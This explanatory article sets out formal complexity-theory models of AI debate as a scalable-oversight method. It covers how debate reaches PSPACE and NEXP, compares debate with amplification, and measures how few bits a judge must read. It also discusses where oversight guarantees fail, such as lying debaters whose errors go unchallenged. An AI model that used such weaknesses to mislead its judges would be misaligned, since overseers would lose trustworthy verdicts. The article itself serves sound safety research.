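# Formal models of AI debate and the questions they can settle

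## What does it mean to treat a debate as a computation?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which of them wins. Proponents hope that systems trained to win these debates will learn to give true answers, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and a small theoretical literature has followed. Theorists model the judge and the debaters as idealised algorithms and prove which questions a judge with limited computational resources can decide correctly with the help of debaters that have far more. Most of their tools come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies questions by the time and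 memory needed to answer them.

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, but people cannot rate output they cannot follow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a careful rater would have to read every line of a very long text to produce one training label. Researchers call the search for ways to check model output with less human effort "scalable oversight", and debate is one of the candidate methods.

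### The debate game

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

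A human judge would follow an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". A debater who drops the disputed point and opens a new one has conceded, which keeps the debate short by limiting it to a single line of argument. From here on, Alice states and defends an answer, and Bob challenges it.

Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain how a short exchange can tell a weak judge something about a hard question. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, can choose a move that no amateur can assess. But the amateur can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best counter-move, then ask the first copy for its reply, and continue until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. The full explanation of why the first move was good or bad is a tree containing every possible continuation. With 100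 legal moves at each of 100 turns, that tree contains 10^200 complete games, of which the amateur has watched one.

One playthrough of a game is evidence about the others only if both players choose well. In a small game, Alice moves left or right, and then Bob does the same. Alice wins if she goes right, whatever Bob does, but if she goes left, she wins after one of his replies and loses after the other. A competent Bob always chooses the reply that beats her, so the judge can infer the value of Alice's move from the result without examining the branches that nobody played. If Bob is careless, Alice sometimes wins after going left, and the judge wrongly concludes that left is a winning move. Much of the later theory concerns how competent Bob has to be and what resources that requires.

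### From one question to a class of questions

Complexity theorists study types of question, such as "is N prime?", and ask how the effort of answering grows as N gets longer. Complexity theory has little to offer on a single question with a fixed answer, such as "is 1,000,003 prime?", because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly and instantly. Theorists write each instance of a type as a string of bits x, and they identify the type with the set L of all instances whose answer is yes. Such a set is called a "language".

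The restriction to yes-or-no answers is less limiting than it seems, because a series of such answers can determine a longer one. For example, if the lowest price of a trip is a whole number of dollars below 1,024, ten questions of the form "Is there a trip for at most k dollars?" are enough to find it, since each answer halves the range of possible prices. Similar series of questions can find other answers of moderate length.

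The judge becomes an algorithm, H, which reads the question and the statements and outputs one bit. In Go, H checks that the moves were legal and counts the score. Theorists require H to run in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. The boundary is crude, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps also counts as polynomial though nobody could run it, but it hardly depends on the kind of computer used. Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters because they wanted to know how much the judge's weakness alone would limit debate.

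### P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether two towns are connected by a road route shorter than 500 kilometres, which satellite navigation systems routinely answer. A polynomial-time judge can answer questions in P without debaters.

NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness, a proposed solution or proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, the employee can easily check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. Colouring a map with three colours so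 that no two neighbouring countries match is another NP problem. Irving and colleagues compare P to training on examples that people can supply themselves, and NP to training in which a person can recognise a good result without being able to produce it.

PSPACE is the set of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. A program can play through every line of the game, erasing each before it starts the next. In the 100-turn game above, it would go through 10^200 games but store only the current line and a short record of which options it has tried at each turn. Irving and colleagues proved that debates with polynomially many turns can answer every question in PSPACE.

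For a problem in NEXP, both the witness and the time needed to check it may be exponential in the length of the question. Suppose a tiler has a dozen tile designs, with rules about which edges may touch, and wants to know whether they can cover a square floor 2^100 tiles wide. The question takes only a few lines to write down, but a layout proving that the answer is "yes" would list about 10^60 tiles, and checking it would require comparing every tile with its neighbours. NEXP enters the debate literature through cross-examination, a later addition to the rules.

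Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than NEXP, so at least one of the steps between them leads to a larger class, but the steps that matter most for debate are only conjectured to do so.

This autumn, AI systems began to settle problems related to those conjectures. P versus NP, the question whether easily checked answers are always easy to find, is still open. On 3 December 2026 Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to resolve it soon. A day later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, discussed proofs of two other prize problems but none of this one in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Nobody has proved P equal to PSPACE either, since NP lies between them and such a proof would also make P equal to NP. Proving that P and PSPACE differ would be a weaker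 result than P ≠ NP, and theorists expect that they do differ, but Bill Gasarch's November roundup of AI results on hardness assumptions, Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), contains no such proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, however, is false. This 1999 conjecture was that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem of choosing true-or-false values for n variables to satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes time 2^(cn) or more for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved it in October 2026 with algorithms whose running time, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), an exponent that grows only slightly more slowly than n. This is still far from polynomial time, and Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*,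 estimates that even an improved version overtakes existing methods on general formulas only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results built on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker assumption that remains plausible.

The PSPACE theorem for debate does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it holds whether or not that hypothesis is true. A proof of P = PSPACE would make the theorem uninteresting, because a polynomial-time judge could then answer every question that the theorem assigns to debate without any debaters.

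### Human judgment as an oracle

An algorithm can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, but no known algorithm can determine whether a contract clause is fair or a summary is misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give every party in their model access to an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no query in a single step without revealing how it reached the answer. The query might be "would a lawyer read this clause as allowing termination without notice?" The oracle mainly represents human judgment, but it can also represent search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. In the simplest version, it always gives the same answer to the same query. A more realistic version is random, so if seven in ten lawyers would say yes to a query, the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.7.

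In practice, a developer has to ask a real person when the judge queries the oracle, but when Alice or Bob queries it, the system predicts what a person would say, using what it learned about human judgment in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the judge's queries, which take a person's time, separately from the judge's running time.

Counting queries also lets us make part of the case for debate without relying on the open conjectures. Suppose a judge working alone must determine whether a 1,000-clause contract has an odd or even number of defective clauses, and each clause needs a human ruling. The judge needs all 1,000 rulings, however fast its computer, because the last ruling can always reverse the result. If debaters can reduce the number of rulings to a handful, that saving holds whether or not P equals PSPACE.

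The complexity classes carry over to this setting. NP with an oracle contains the questions whose witnesses an algorithm can check in polynomial time with the help of human rulings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these arguably the most important questions for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and gives a long argument that the plan will work.

In the oracle model, the correct answer is by definition whatever the computation outputs when the oracle supplies the rulings. If lawyers systematically misread a certain kind of clause, their misreading counts as correct, and a perfect debate will reproduce it.

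### What it means to settle a class of questions

A debate protocol is a set of rules that fix who speaks when, what the judge checks and how the debaters are rewarded. A protocol that works has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when the true answer is yes and Alice defends it honestly, the judge sides with her whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the true answer is no and Bob argues honestly, the judge sides with him whatever Alice does. Neither property is enough alone, because a judge who always sides with Alice gives perfect completeness and one who always sides with Bob gives perfect soundness.

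With a random oracle nobody can promise victory every time, so the definitions use two thresholds, c above one half and s below it. In the notation of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where x is the question and L the set of questions whose answer is yes:

- Completeness: if x is in L, then for every possible Bob, the judge accepts with probability at least c.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then for every possible Alice, the judge accepts with probability at most s.

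The gap between the thresholds c and s can be small, because repeating the debate widens it. If the right side wins each debate with probability at least two thirds, the majority verdict of 101 debates has less than a one percent chance of being wrong. If nothing is random, c is 1 and s is 0.

Soundness guarantees less here than in the older theory of interactive proofs, where one powerful party tries to convince a checker. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound proof system of that kind resists every cheating party without help, whereas debate assumes that one of the two AI systems is truthful. The definition above covers every possible Alice but only the honest Bob, so completeness and soundness guarantee nothing if Alice lies and Bob lets it pass.

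Theorists say that a protocol "settles" or "decides" a class of questions when both properties hold for every question type in the class, with a judge suited to that type. This means that whichever side has the right answer has a winning strategy. In a debate of two statements with no randomness, Alice can win on question q exactly when there is some statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Her statement must therefore win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

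Proving that a winning strategy exists does not show that a trained system will find it. Mathematicians knew early in the twentieth century that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997, and that program still did not play perfectly. Irving and colleagues present their complexity results as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They rest the usefulness of debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter that may hold in one setting and fail in another. Their approach also needs stable training, because debaters might learn honesty, forget through lack of practice how to answer a liar, and then lose to the next liar that training produces.

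Later theorists have formalized some of this. A winning strategy that takes longer than the age of the universe to compute is of no use to a real debater, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the honest strategy to run in polynomial time even against an opponent with no such limit. One can then prove or disprove the claim about lies and refutations for a given protocol. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) model training more closely. They draw questions at random from a distribution, as a developer would, and count a protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all of those questions correctly in every equilibrium of the resulting game. An equilibrium is, roughly, a pair of strategies that neither debater has an incentive to change. A training process that keeps improving both debaters may settle at an equilibrium, but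 the theorem does not show that it will.

In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. In a debate that ends in a win or a loss, a strategy that beats every opponent is dominant, so an honest debater who has one doesn't need to guess what the opponent is planning.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and plays the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that gives the leader the best outcome, given that reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) make Alice the leader because they construct Bob's strategy by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed first.

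## Which questions could debaters with unlimited computing power settle?

Debate settles exactly the questions in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge runs in polynomial time, and both the number of statements and the length of each are polynomial in the length of the question. The proof by Irving and colleagues that debate can settle every question in PSPACE is easiest to follow by adding one statement at a time.

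### Adding one statement at a time

Without a debate, the judge H reads the question q and answers it, which gives the class P. If Alice may make one statement x, she can win whenever some x makes H accept. This condition is written ∃x. H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". It gives the class NP, because x is a witness that H checks.

A single statement cannot show that something is the best of its kind. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is whether the best holiday destination is north of the equator, and Alice answers "Alaska". A judge who can compare any two destinations still cannot tell whether a better one exists. If Bob may reply, he will name a better destination whenever there is one, so Alice can win only by naming the best. The formula is now ∃x∀y. H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all", and the class is called Σ₂P.

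Bob's reply may also have a hidden flaw. For example, Bob says "Bali", Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each further statement adds a quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob.

| Statements | Alice can win when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
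| n, a fixed number | ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) | ΣₙP |
| polynomial in the length of q | the same formula, with n growing | PSPACE |

The classes of questions that debates with a fixed number of statements can settle make up the "polynomial hierarchy". Theorists expect each extra statement to let debates settle more questions, but they have not proved it, and if P equals NP, all of these classes equal P.

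The last row is the surprising one, because an algorithm limited to polynomial memory, as in PSPACE, can take exponential time, while the debate and the judge's work are both short. Alice and Bob keep the debate short by repeatedly cutting the long computation in half.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving with the problem of counting the primes below 2^n. For n = 100, there are about 10^30 numbers below 2^n, and the fastest method they cite takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^15. The judge cannot carry out that many steps, but it can add and can test whether a single number is prime.

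Alice states the total and then the subtotal for each half of the range. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. Bob picks the half whose subtotal he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test.

There are 11 primes below 32. Suppose Alice claims 12.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
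|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 26 is not prime, 27 is | 27 |

After five halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge finds that 27 = 3 × 9, so Bob wins.

Alice could have moved her mistake to another part of the range, but not removed it. Her subtotals have to add up to a total that is too high, so at least one is wrong. If she understates one half and overstates the other by more, both are wrong and Bob can challenge either. If she had said 11 and split it correctly into 6 and 5, every claim she made, including the one about the final number, would have been true, and Bob would have lost whatever he challenged. For the primes below 2^100, the debate takes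 100 halvings, and the judge still tests only one number.

### Running a simulation

The same method works for a simulation in which each state fully determines the next. Alice gives the final state and the state halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this with that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge runs.

A very small simulation starts with 3 and, at each step, doubles the number and keeps the last two digits. The sequence is 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 92, 84, 68, so the result after eight steps is 68. Alice claims 78.

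- She says that the number after step 4 is 48. That is right, so Bob challenges the second half.
- She says that the number after step 6 is 92. That is also right, so Bob challenges steps 7 and 8.
- She says that the number after step 7 is 89, when it is really 84. Bob challenges step 7, and the judge doubles 92, gets 184, keeps 84 and rules against Alice.

Bob has to choose his challenges a little more carefully here than with the primes. Alice's last step, from 89 to 78, is a correct doubling, so he would have lost by challenging it. He should compare each midpoint with the correct state, then challenge the first half if the midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right. The disputed stretch then always begins with a correct state and ends with an incorrect one, so it must contain a faulty step.

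A simulation of 2^60 (about 10^18) steps needs 60 midpoints. Alice must write out the complete state at each midpoint, which limits the state to polynomial size. The steps must also be deterministic, since Alice could choose the noise in a noisy simulation to suit herself.

### Why this covers all of PSPACE

Any algorithm with polynomial memory is a simulation of this kind. Its state, which theorists call a configuration, consists of the contents of its memory and its current place in the program and the input. This gives a proof for the whole class.

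1. Let M be an algorithm that answers the question using s bits of memory, where s is polynomial in the length of the question. M has roughly 2^s possible configurations. If it ever returned to an earlier one it would loop forever, so it must halt within about 2^s steps.
2. Alice claims that M answers "yes". In other words, M gets from its starting configuration to the one that outputs "yes" within 2^s steps.
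3. She states the configuration at the midpoint.
4. Bob picks the half that he says is false, and Alice states the midpoint of that half.
5. After about s rounds the claim concerns one step of M, and the judge checks it against M's program.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can state the real midpoint every time, and both halves will be true. If it is false, at least one half is false whichever midpoint she invents, because two true halves would make the whole true. Each statement is about s bits long and there are about s of them, so the debate is about s² bits long, which is still polynomial. In the notation of the table, Alice's midpoints are the ∃ moves and Bob's choices are the ∀ moves. To defend the answer "no", Alice uses the same method to argue that M reaches the configuration that outputs "no".

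Irving and colleagues use a shorter argument. They cite the textbook theorem that every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula with alternating quantifiers, and then let Alice and Bob choose the values of its variables.

Debate of this form can settle only questions in PSPACE. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) gives the reason in a footnote: an algorithm can work out who would win by trying every possible debate in turn, which takes only polynomial memory.

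Some questions need more rounds than a developer will allow. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should then be able to win the debate by showing that the question is out of reach. In a debate limited to 100 moves about who wins a board game, Alice might claim that the game will last too long to decide. She and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to avoid losing. If Bob has not won after 100 moves, Alice has shown that the question is out of reach.

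### Alternation and competing provers

Most of this theory is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At an existential branch it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. This can be read as a game in which one player picks the continuation at existential branches and an opponent picks it at universal ones. They proved that such a machine can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE in polynomial time, using the midpoint argument in one direction and a search through all the branches in the other. They also showed that a machine with polynomial memory and no time limit can answer every question in EXP, the class that an ordinary algorithm can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. *How to Have a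 Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper on AI debate, traces the idea of unlimited provers arguing before a polynomial-time judge back to this work.

The translation into debates was also in print before 2018. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined two candidates debating before a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of what they say. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2014) showed how to turn any alternating machine into a judge. The debaters tell the judge which branch to follow, and a debater who names a branch that the program does not allow loses at once. The paper's results also show that what a debate can settle depends heavily on the judge's resources. A judge that makes no random choices and has only logarithmic memory can settle only problems in P, even with unlimited debaters. If it has polynomial memory and unlimited time, it can settle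 EXP. Letting a polynomial-time judge toss coins does not take these debates beyond PSPACE.

Keeping secrets from the debaters helps the judge. In a "refereed game", two debaters with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides, and the judge can send each of them messages that the other does not see. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in EXP this way. Their proof uses arithmetization, according to Gutoski and Watrous's *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. This technique turns a computation into equations between polynomials, which the judge can test at random points. If the judge's coin tosses are public, the class of problems it can settle shrinks back to PSPACE, according to the entry on refereed games in the online catalogue *Class Description*.

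### Cross-examination and NEXP

In an ordinary debate, Alice must be able to write down whatever she makes claims about. She cannot do this for the earlier question of whether a given set of tile designs can cover a square floor 2^100 tiles wide. Cutting the floor in half does not help, because she would have to state the tiles along the cut so that both sides can match them, and that row has 2^100 tiles. She can only describe the row vaguely, which lets her change what she meant later.

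Barnes and colleagues met a milder form of this problem in debates between people over physics puzzles, and they illustrate it with a count of primes. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three of them are at most 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob objects that only 7 is between 5 and 10, she says she was including 5, and if he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says she wasn't including it the second time. Here Bob can ask which she means before he decides what to attack. But a claim about an exponentially large object can have exponentially many readings, and no reasonable number of questions in the debate will establish which one Alice means.

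Their remedy is cross-examination, which lets Bob question copies of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. A copy doesn't know what has happened since or what Bob has asked the other copies, so it cannot adjust its answer to the attack Bob is planning.

For the floor, Bob asks each copy about one position, such as which tile goes in row 17, column 4,002. The copies can be consistent only if they follow a plan that Alice settled beforehand, with one answer for every position. Such a plan is a complete layout of about 10^60 tiles, and Alice is committed to it although nobody has written it down. If no valid layout exists, two neighbouring tiles somewhere in hers do not match. Bob finds them, asks one copy about the first tile and another copy about its neighbour, and shows the two answers to the judge. He uses two copies because a single copy that heard both questions could invent a pair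 that fits.

Barnes and colleagues sketch the general proof for a computation that takes exponentially many steps and has a state too large for the judge to read.

- Alice claims a false final state. Bob can ask copies of her from the start of the debate for any single bit of any intermediate state.
- Suppose that for every bit, the copies give one answer more than half the time. Those majority answers together form a full record of the computation, and since it ends in the wrong state, it must contain a faulty step.
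- Bob halves his way towards that step, as he did in the short simulation.
- When one step is left, only a few bits are involved, and the judge can read them. If Alice gives the bits in the record, the judge sees that the step breaks the rules. If she changes one, Bob asks several fresh copies for that bit and quotes an answer that contradicts her.
- If the copies do not have a majority answer for some bit, Bob can quote two that disagree.

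For questions in NEXP, the record also includes the witness, such as the layout of the tiles. Complexity theorists found in 1991 that keeping provers apart has the same power without an opponent. Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in NEXP. Adding more copies of Alice is unlikely to extend the range of questions further, because the copies are in effect a team whose members cannot confer. *Lecture 20* (Demaine and Heroor, 2014) places team games with hidden information and a bounded number of moves within NEXP.

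Copying a debater is easy when the debater is a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can run the model several times, or ask it the question again with the earlier messages deleted from its input. It is harder to ensure that Bob knows what Alice's copies would answer, which he needs to know to tell where her unwritten record goes wrong. If Bob has unlimited computing power, he can find out by simulating her. For real systems, Barnes and colleagues rely on the two debaters being copies of each other, so that each knows what the other knows. This does not obviously follow, since two copies of one model may spend their effort on different parts of a problem. Irving and colleagues had proposed letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate values that a neural network computes, from earlier turns, which would reduce the difference between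 what the two debaters know.

Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to some copies of itself while coordinating with others, and training on such a game might never converge. The NEXP result therefore has a weaker link to training than the PSPACE result, where the players see every move and one side always has a winning strategy.

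### Why amplification reaches the same class

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand another proposal, iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier subquestions. An AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer on its own, so that the person and the improved system together can answer harder questions.

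Halving works in amplification too. To find the state of a simulation after 2^60 steps, the person asks the system for the state after the first 2^59 steps, and then asks where another 2^59 steps lead from there. The system has learned to answer each question as the person would, by splitting it again. After 60 splits, the question concerns a single step, which the person can do unaided. To count primes, the person asks for the count in each half of the range and adds the two. Amplification uses the answers for both halves, whereas a debate examines only the half that Bob selects. Irving and colleagues describe debate as matching the definition of PSPACE in terms of games of polynomial length, and amplification as matching the definition in terms of recursion of polynomial depth.

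In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) proves that amplification reaches PSPACE with an even simpler strategy. The person carries out one step of the algorithm, writes down the new contents of its memory, and asks the system what the algorithm will output from there. A perfectly trained system is right when the algorithm is one step from finishing, and therefore also when it is two steps away, and so on back to the start. This chain of questions can be exponentially long. Hubinger added a note to the post citing a later result that this type of recursion reaches EXP, which is consistent with the 1981 theorem about branching machines with polynomial memory and no time limit. Amplification and debate therefore reach the same class only if the recursion has polynomial depth. Hubinger also shows that if the questions may contain pointers to texts of unlimited length,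 amplification can settle every question that any algorithm can answer. If perfect training is assumed, a small change in the rules can greatly enlarge the class, so the size of the class alone is a poor reason to prefer one method.

Debate and amplification also differ in more practical ways. If a person can compare two destinations, a debate about the best holiday needs only two statements, because Bob will name a better destination if there is one. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, which takes 20 levels for a million destinations. It also relies on a person to think of subquestions that would expose a mistake, whereas in debate Bob does this. Irving and colleagues note that training the question-asking part of the amplification system to expose mistakes made by the answering part could remove this difference.

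### What the theorem takes for granted

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that Bob can find a false subclaim however much computation that takes. In the debate about the primes below 32, he had to know that there are five primes from 16 to 31 before he could challenge Alice's count of six. If he had challenged the range from 0 to 15 instead, where her count was right, she could have answered truthfully from then on and won with a false total. If Bob had chosen halves at random, his chance of reaching 27 would have been 1 in 32. With 100 halvings and a single error hidden in the same way, it would be 1 in 2^100.

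The judge sees only a few sums and one primality test, so these support Alice's total only if Bob would have found any error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power too strong, and most later theory tries to do without it.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader objects that if P is smaller than PSPACE and no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then nobody can build a system that plays these games perfectly. The arguments for the safety of debate and amplification are about perfect play, the reader argues, so they do not establish that the systems people can build will be safe. Another commenter replies that perfect play is still worth understanding, just as engineers have more confidence in a learning algorithm if they can prove that it would find the best policy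 given unlimited resources. Both points seem right. The theorem rules out the possibility that a liar could beat even a perfect opponent because the judge is too weak, but it does not show how an imperfect opponent would do.

The second commenter also doubts that a polynomial-time algorithm is a good stand-in for a person. People can solve small instances of NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, whereas a human judge has a fixed number of hours. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies, and take them as evidence that debate may be limited only by the strength of the models and the quality of their training, not by the judge's weakness.

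## How much of a debate must the judge read?

A polynomial-time judge can still have more to read than any person could. If the question is n = 1,000 bits long and the transcript is n³ bits long, the judge faces a billion bits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how few of them the judge needs to see. In their model, the debaters write as much as they like. The judge then looks up single bits of the question or transcript, and can choose each one based on the bits already seen. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of lookups, in the question and transcript combined, with which some debate protocol always gives the right verdict, provided that the debater with the right answer argues honestly.

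### Checking a single gate

The main protocol uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is. For any polynomial-time algorithm and any input length, some circuit with polynomially many gates computes the same outputs. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes f, and the judge and both debaters know how its gates are connected.

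1. Alice claims that the answer is "yes" and writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. He picks one whose value does not follow from its two inputs or, if Alice's own list ends in "no", the last gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log s bits (logarithms here are to base 2), and then three more bits: the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If an input comes straight from the question, the judge looks it up there.
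4. The judge sides with Bob if the three bits break the gate's rule, or if the gate is the last one and its value is "no". Otherwise Alice wins.

If the answer is "yes", Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no fault to point to. If the answer is "no", her list must contain a fault, because a list in which every gate follows from its inputs is the real computation, which ends in "no". So DQC(f) is at most log s + 3. For a circuit of about a million gates (2^20), the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and 3 to check it, and doubling the circuit adds one more bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, although Bob doesn't question copies of Alice here.

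A judge working alone on the 1,000-clause contract from earlier needs every ruling to tell whether the number of defective clauses is odd or even. A chain of 999 XOR gates can track this with a running tally of "odd" or "even". Alice writes down all the tallies and ends with "even", when the truth is "odd". Bob points out that her tally is "odd" both before and after clause 612, which is defective and should have changed it. The judge reads ten bits to find the gate, two tallies, and one ruling on clause 612. If Bob had picked the first gate, which combines clauses 1 and 2, the judge would have needed two rulings.

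A second protocol needs slightly fewer lookups for shallow circuits. It adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson invented to study circuit depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. In a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates, the debaters start at the output and move down one level at a time. At an AND gate, the debater who says the gate's value is 0 chooses an input that they say is 0. At an OR gate, the debater who says the gate's value is 1 chooses an input that they say is 1. The path ends at a bit of the question, and that bit decides the debate. The judge reads one bit for each level and then the final bit, so a balanced tree over 1,024 input bits needs 11 lookups, compared with 13 for the gate-by-gate protocol. For a circuit with a million gates and 1,000 levels, however, this protocol needs 1,001 lookups, while the gate-by-gate protocol needs only 23.

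### The least a judge can read

No protocol can do much better when every bit of the question matters. The judge's first lookup is always in the same place. The second can be in one of two places, depending on the first answer, the third in one of four, and so on. With ℓ lookups, the judge can therefore look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places across all possible debates. If these places leave out a bit of the question, the judge can't distinguish questions that differ only in that bit, even though some pair of them has different right answers. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, which makes ℓ greater than log n. The minimum is 10 lookups for the contract, where the protocol uses 13, and 21 for the parity of 2^20 bits, where it uses 23.

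The number of lookups a judge needs depends on the size of the circuit as well as the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only about 20 lookups, whatever the complexity of the problem, which is too generous as a general rule. If the circuit has n³ gates, their protocol takes 63 lookups for an input of 2^20 (about a million) bits, though that is still a very small number.

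### Why the class is PSPACE/poly

The paper's main theorem is that the functions with a debate query complexity of O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. One half of the proof applies the gate-by-gate protocol to the judge. Alice and Bob first hold the ordinary debate about a PSPACE question. The judge runs in polynomial time, so a circuit whose number of gates, m, is polynomial in n can do the judge's work. Alice adds the value of every gate to the end of the transcript, and Bob names a faulty one. The new judge reads log m + 3 bits, which is O(log n). Repeating this step on the new judge doesn't help, because each repetition adds three bits.

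For the other half, suppose that a judge needs only a·log n lookups for some constant a. Then there are fewer than n^a places where the judge might look. The debaters can skip every round the judge never looks at, because a debater whose next move depends on a skipped message can imagine one. This leaves a debate of polynomial length. The judge's rule for where to look next also fits into a table of polynomial size, with a row for each sequence of bits the judge could have seen so far.

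That table is the reason for the "/poly". The definition of debate query complexity doesn't require a single method for producing the judge's rule at every input length, so the table for questions of 1,000 bits may be unrelated to the one for questions of 1,001. Theorists call such a table "advice". It is a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question, and it need not be computable. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with advice, and it includes some problems that no algorithm can solve. In one such problem, all computer programs are numbered, and the answer to every question of length n is "yes" if program n eventually halts and "no" otherwise. The judge needs no lookups to answer, because the table already contains the right answer for each length. The theorem is therefore informative about a real judge only when somebody can write down the table or the circuit.

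### What debates could tell us about circuits

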